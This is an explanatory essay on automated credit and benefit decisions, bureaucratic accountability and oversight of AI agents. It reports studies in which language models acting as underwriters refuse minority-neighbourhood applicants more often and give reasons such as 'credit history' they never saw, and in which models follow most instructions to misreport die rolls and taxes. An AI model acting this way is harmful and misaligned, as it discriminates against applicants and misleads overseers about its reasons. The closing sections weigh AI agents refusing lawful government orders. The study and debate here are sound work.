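Fourcade and Healy argue that credit scoring changed inequality in America by leading banks to serve more people and rank them all. Banks had previously refused to serve some people, sometimes excluding whole neighbourhoods because of race. Fourcade and Healy call a person's place in such a ranking a "classification situation", adapting Weber's idea that people share a class when their chances in life depend on the same position in a market. Weber himself mentioned creditors and debtors as an example.

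Between 1989 and 2007, the share of the poorest fifth of American households with an everyday bank account rose from 56% to 75%. Over roughly the same period, more people in nearly every social category reported trouble getting ordinary credit. Payday lenders, who advance money against a borrower's wages and require a bank account, grew quickly. The gap between interest rates for people with high and low scores widened. Insurers and employers began using scores too, so a bad year could hurt someone in several markets. People with no score, most of them poor, were at the very bottom.

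The idea that poor people should get easier terms because they were poor gave way to the idea that terms should depend only on past borrowing. This is a move from substantive to formal rationality and, as usual with such moves, it means that lenders no longer consider the borrower's circumstances. A credit file records a missed payment as the borrower's choice, whether she spent the money on a holiday or lost her job.

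Scoring was not the only cause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not enforce their limits on interest rates against national banks based in other states, and many Americans borrow for things that a welfare state would otherwise pay for. In a 2009 survey, 38% of people who had bank accounts but also used lenders such as payday firms had used those lenders for basic expenses. When Fourcade and Healy wrote, France had about 0.17 personal credit cards per adult, compared with 5.2 in the United States, so a French person's score, if they had one, would have mattered less. Fourcade and Healy do not estimate how much inequality scoring caused. Some people whom a bank would once have refused may well prefer an expensive loan to none.

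### Which predictors people accept

Lenders tend to justify using data by showing that it is predictive. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) tested whether the public accepts this justification. She told 1,095 US adults that a lender and a car insurer had found 16 kinds of data statistically useful, then asked how fair it was to use them.

About 68% of respondents thought it fair for a lender to use a credit score, but only 36% thought it fair for a car insurer to do so. For speeding tickets, 75% approved of insurers using them and 33% approved of lenders doing so. Respondents wanted the data to relate to the decision in a way that made sense to them. One wrote that missing a credit card payment had no bearing on how safely they drove.

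The more common objection was that a category lumped together people whose behavior differed morally. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a lender's use of the number of past addresses was fair (36%) or unfair (37%). They pointed out that some moves follow an eviction, while others are for a new job or to be near family. The woman whose risk score rose because she moved in with her dying mother could have made the same complaint. About three-quarters of respondents thought lenders could fairly use rent payments, which could also add information to a short credit history.

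Legislators have raised similar objections. Kiviat's earlier study, *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), examined disputes over credit scores in car insurance. According to a summary by The Society Pages, policymakers sought exemptions for "extraordinary life circumstances" such as the death of a spouse or child. Such an exemption brings back some of the loan officer's work, because somebody has to decide which circumstances are extraordinary.

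These are opinions about fairness, and people can be wrong about what predicts default. Kiviat also didn't tell respondents who would gain or lose access to credit, and that information might have changed some answers. But her results help explain why people can feel insulted by an accurate score.

### Language models as underwriters

Researchers have begun asking language models to decide on mortgage applications. Early experiments stated the applicant's race in the prompt, which few real lenders would do. Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real ones and found racial disparities in its decisions. Cook and Kazinnik found racial gaps larger than those in past lending.

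In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied the neighbourhood instead. They gave four small models two versions of each of 8,373 applications that lenders in five states had refused. The applicant's income, debts and loan were the same in both. One version kept the real neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other substituted a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region.

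Three of the four models refused applications more often when the home was in a minority neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same people appeared to be buying in white areas. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B's decisions became more unequal when it was told to obey anti-discrimination law.

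The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions would have found little wrong. But the reasons it gave differed by neighbourhood. The models had to choose from nine standard codes, including debt, collateral and "Other". Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, Mistral gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of those in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those in white ones. A model specially trained on finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history.

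Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of real refusals from 2018 to 2021 in which human lenders also used "Other" more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. The experiment made bias more likely because it gave the models the percentage of minority residents but no credit scores, which are missing from the public data, so the models had little other information to use. A lender could leave the percentage out, as the automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already leave out neighbourhood location. The prompts also used a format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions against bias. The gaps found in the experiment are therefore not good estimates for the much stronger models that a bank would be likely to buy in late 2026. The test is still worth copying because it checks the reasons as well as the decisions.

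### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that uses a scorecard can calculate its reasons for a refusal. Compared with the best possible answers, the woman with the boiler lost 30 points for her card balance and 20 for the length of her credit history. The lender refused her mainly for those two reasons, and she can check both. She can also pay down the card and apply again. A language model that writes "credit history" without having seen one gives her a reason that looks the same but that she could never put right.

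US law requires lenders to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific and state the principal grounds, and a lender can't just refer to its internal standards. Agarwal and colleagues think that giving "Other" as a reason, without explanation, comes close to breaking this rule.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, weakened another part of the regulation. Since 1977 Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but harmed a protected group more than others without sufficient business reason. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that the new rule, which followed a presidential order of April 2025, removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026.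 According to the abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule amended the provisions on the effects test, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, so the duty to give reasons remains.

An American can therefore still find out why a lender refused her, but the CFPB no longer treats an unintended racial gap in a lender's scores as a breach of the Act. Such gaps can still be challenged under other laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, has not changed. States also have their own laws, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes a settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. It is unclear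 whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. This left a gap when one company calculated a credit score and another used it, because the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the score worked. The EU Court of Justice closed the gap in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where another firm "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract. An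 agency therefore can't avoid the rule just by leaving the final decision to its customer.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and if it claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against her rights, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court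 says* (2025).

For a scorecard, a short list of facts and their effect on the total would probably satisfy the ruling. What would satisfy it for a language model is less clear, because the model's written explanation may not match what produced the answer. The right to an explanation is also slow to use. The Vienna court sent its questions to Luxembourg in February 2022, three years before the customer learned what kind of explanation she could demand.

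## Who can answer for an automated decision or refuse an unlawful order?

The Austrian phone customer won a right to an explanation, but explaining a decision is only part of answering for it. Somebody also has to be able to change the decision and take the blame if it was wrong. A responsible official can do that, and can also refuse an unlawful order. Software can print reasons or decline a request, but it cannot be fired or jailed. The predictions that nobody will answer for automated decisions and that software will obey any order both start from this difference, although offices run by people have often avoided blame too.

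### Rule by Nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". A large administration divides its work among so many bureaus that the people it governs can't find anyone to hold responsible. Arendt thought bureaucracy was the most tyrannical kind of rule because nobody is left to answer for what it does.

Hannah Arendt held officials personally responsible. After the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, she wrote that a court tries a person, not a system. If the defendant says he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one and why he remained one.

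In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. People often blame whoever is at the top, but a minister may have known nothing about the fault. Blaming the whole department gives no individual a reason to behave better. Thompson argued for judging officials individually, by what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

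Software increases the number of people who shape a decision. In the funeral case, legislators set the savings limit, a policy officer decided that debts don't count, a programmer left them off the form, and a clerk clicked to confirm the refusal. If the office uses a model, a supplier's engineers also chose how to train it, and they may never have read the benefit law. Thompson's method can still work, but only if somebody recorded who made each choice.

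### Who takes the blame

The blame often falls on the person nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. A human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if they had little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

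Schmitz and Bryson argue that an accountable official needs both room to decide and a reason to fear punishment. Someone in a moral crumple zone has a reason to fear punishment but no room to decide. A clerk who has to confirm the program's result for 30 claimants a day could easily end up in this position.

Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody gets the blame for a decision. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat complains to the gate agent, who is applying a company policy and can't change it. The managers who wrote the policy never hear the complaint. Davies holds that people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An accountability sink needs only a rule and a service counter where staff apply it, so offices had them long before they had AI.

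In ordinary cases, an office's staff can tell claimants that the system decided, and when a case reaches the newspapers, managers in the same office can blame the clerk who approved the decision. Elish and Davies both argue from striking cases, and neither measures whether automated offices shift responsibility in these ways more often than paper-based ones.

### Sinks as design choices

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that people overlook because they treat something that can't bear responsibility as if it could. A human-like interface encourages this mistake, as does the idea that deleting a faulty system punishes it. Schmitz and Bryson compare deleting a system to swatting a fly.

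They deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable. Designers and managers decide whether a system keeps records and whose name goes on a decision, so an office that ends up with a sink has in effect chosen one. Their framework has three steps:

1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people, who in turn answer to elected officials.
2. Make sure that staff can verify that the system is working correctly.
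3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor "stewardship", the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

The second step doesn't require knowing how a model works inside. If an AI system highlights where two documents disagree, an official can check by reading both. A risk score is harder to check, because the office would have to investigate many people like the woman to verify her score of 0.27. The clerk with her file therefore can't answer for the score. The manager who chose the model and saw its test results should answer for it.

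Verification also takes time, as the studies of human review showed, and managers who benefit from not hearing complaints have little reason to fund it. Schmitz and Bryson respond by showing that the alternative is feasible, so that an office with an ethics sink looks plainly negligent.

### Bureaucracy as a way of answering

The sociologist Paul du Gay defended bureaucracy in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000). He argued against Zygmunt Bauman, who had claimed that bureaucratic routine dulled officials' moral sense and helped make the Holocaust possible, and against management reformers who wanted civil servants to act like entrepreneurs. In du Gay's view, officials who set aside their private enthusiasms and follow procedure are meeting a moral demand of their office. Files, fixed responsibilities and a chain of command leading to a minister also allow a parliament or a court to find out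 who did what.

Robodebt partly supports du Gay, because a royal commission traced the early legal warnings. But the commission did so years later, using powers that no claimant has to compel evidence. An office that replaces its officials and their notes with a program's output also gives up much of what du Gay was defending.

### Overseeing an agent after its approval

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials at six German agencies to examine whether public bodies are equipped to oversee language-model agents (*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*). At these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity approve or veto a digital project when it starts or changes, but they seldom review it afterwards. Project staff often described their relationship with these units as adversarial, and some scaled back their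 plans before asking for approval.

This routine suits software that does the same thing every day. An AI agent takes many steps that nobody approved individually, may use several departments' databases, and can behave differently from one run to the next. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the staff who work with the agent, with some central coordination. Yet their interviewees said that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and very heavy workloads. Giving them the duty without the time to do it would create more moral crumple zones. The study is small, and the researchers found all six officials through a course on AI, so other agencies may be even less prepared.

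The person who approves an agent also needs evidence that it works. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare agents. They looked for tests with connected, realistic tasks from the public sector and results that cover performance, cost and fairness. No test met all six criteria. These criteria are demanding, and a test that leaves out cost can still be informative. But none of them concerns whether an agent refuses unlawful instructions, so an agent could do well on a test that met all six and still obey an unlawful instruction.

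### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk most AI systems that help to decide on public benefits, creditworthiness, or visa and asylum applications. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

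Before first using such a system, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Lenders that use AI to score people have the same duty.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, dates the amending regulation to 8 July 2026.

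Systems already in use by then have longer to comply. A benefits office that installs one in November 2027 and does not significantly change the system's design has until 2 August 2030. A private lender in the same position has no deadline unless it makes such a change. The amendment also lets an office meet part of the rights assessment by referring to its existing data protection assessment, and provides for a standard questionnaire. That will save work, but an office can fill in a questionnaire about its override without finding out whether anyone has time to use it.

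The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

### Weber's obedient official

An official who can answer for a decision may still have made it on someone else's orders. Weber warned that a bureaucracy will work for whoever gains control of it, even an occupying army, which only has to replace the top officials while the rest carry on much as before.

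In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber added that an official may object to an order he thinks is wrong, but must carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it if his superior insists. Weber believed that the whole apparatus would collapse without this discipline, and he left responsibility for the order with the politician who gave it.

German law now demands less obedience than Weber did. A federal official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior and then, if necessary, the next one up. If that higher superior confirms the order, the official must obey but is no longer personally responsible, and can ask for the confirmation in writing. The official must still refuse if the order violates human dignity or is recognisably an offence. According to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), soldiers in the United States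 have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, while civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but the extent of that right is unclear.

### Delay, leaks and resignation

Officials can also resist in less formal ways, such as delay. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of President Nixon's election opponent and asked for investigations. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and opened no investigations. Delay like this forces a superior either to drop a request or to press it more openly, so that other people witness it.

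A leak involves people whom the superior does not control. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on a secret history of the Vietnam War, gave the history to the press, and the public learned how successive governments had misled them. Resignation also draws attention, but it seldom stops an order. In 1973 the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening, though the outcry badly weakened Nixon.

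Even mostly obedient officials can be a check on an unlawful order if it needs many of them to cooperate. If it needs ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If one model with the same 90% chance does all ten jobs and complies in the first, it will probably comply in the other nine, so the chance of full compliance stays close to 90%. Real officials do not decide independently, since they watch their colleagues, and a manager can often work around one who refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues still consider a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny.

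The safeguard often fails, as it did for four years under Robodebt. Officials can also use delay and leaks against a lawful policy they dislike.

### People and models told to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models respond to dishonest instructions. In one task, someone reports ten die rolls and earns one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time pays most. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for an agent to do the reporting. The agents were 975 other people, who earned money for following their instructions, and the models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

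A second task was closer to administration. Participants earned income by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. Declaring no income counted as full cheating.

Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Almost all the people and models complied when the instruction was to be honest.

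Warnings reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating much less in the three newer models than in GPT-4. This is a problem for an office, because a manager who wants an agent to do something unlawful may also control its instructions and could leave the ban out.

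Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheated more when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, and only half when they chose examples to train a machine on. When they instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A manager who tells a debt-recovery agent to maximise recoveries is in a similar position. If the agent then breaks the law, investigators will find no unlawful order in the files, which makes Thompson's problem even harder.

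The experiments probably overstate how often officials would refuse. The human agents were strangers working online for small sums, with no superior to displease. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were the strongest electric shocks available because a researcher in the room told them to continue. The models tested were far less capable than those of late 2026. The strictness of newer models towards people who want help evading a rule also shows that developers can train models to refuse. So the results support the prediction of unconditional obedience for these models and tasks, but don't establish it for a current AI agent in a real office.

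### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI agents to refuse unlawful orders. They distinguish a law-following AI, which is loyal to the person it works for only within the law, from an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would harm that person too much. An agent that does exactly what its user wants can still be a henchman, if the user wants one. The proposal extends to AI a principle that already applies to people. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law has always assumed that human agents keep an independent duty to obey it, whatever their employer says.

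One of their examples shows how liability and refusal are connected. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden, angry at a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under US law he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, he couldn't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. The staff who withheld the medicine acted on a false note, and the state itself may be immune. He might have nobody to hold liable, so his best protection would have been an agent that refused to forge the note.

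O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require tests before an AI agent takes a government role in which breaking the law could endanger life or liberty. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that the tests should check whether an agent obeys the law even when told not to. Courts could also set aside directives issued by an "AI henchman", an agent that would break the law on instruction, and legislators could remove the immunities that block claims against the government.

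The proposal does nothing about orders that are cruel but lawful, such as a harsh repayment rule that the highest court has upheld. Laws written for people may also fit AI agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when one person does them but not at an AI system's speed and scale, and that legal concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to machines.

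### A machine that refuses a government

An AI agent that can refuse an aspiring dictator's orders can also refuse those of an elected government. The discipline Weber expected of officials has a democratic purpose, because voters choose ministers but not civil servants. When one official wrongly refuses a lawful order, a colleague can carry it out, but if every office runs the same model, a mistaken refusal could stop a policy nationwide. Unelected employees of a private company would have shaped that refusal.

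Such mistakes are likely, because much of the law is open to argument. A new government may act on a reading of a statute that its opponents reject and no court has considered. An agent may also keep applying a law after it has changed, as Australia's compliance software did when it continued to cancel payments automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is that agents should follow the law in preference to a set of moral values. A legislature can change the law, but it does not vote on a company's list of values. They leave open how strictly an agent should obey and how it should settle doubtful cases. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

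The German procedure for objecting to orders suggests a compromise. An AI agent could refuse outright only when an order is plainly criminal. In doubtful cases it would stop, state its objection and wait for a named official to confirm the order in writing. The government could still act, and a court would later know which official to question. The agent would not leak files or secretly work slowly, because doing so would make it untrustworthy for every other purpose.

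This would still not stop a government determined to have an obedient agent, since it could retrain the model or buy another. Schmitz and Bryson suggest testing in advance whether a hostile new government could quickly turn an office's systems against the constitution. Such a test is of little use if the government that controls the agent also chooses the testers and can keep the results secret.
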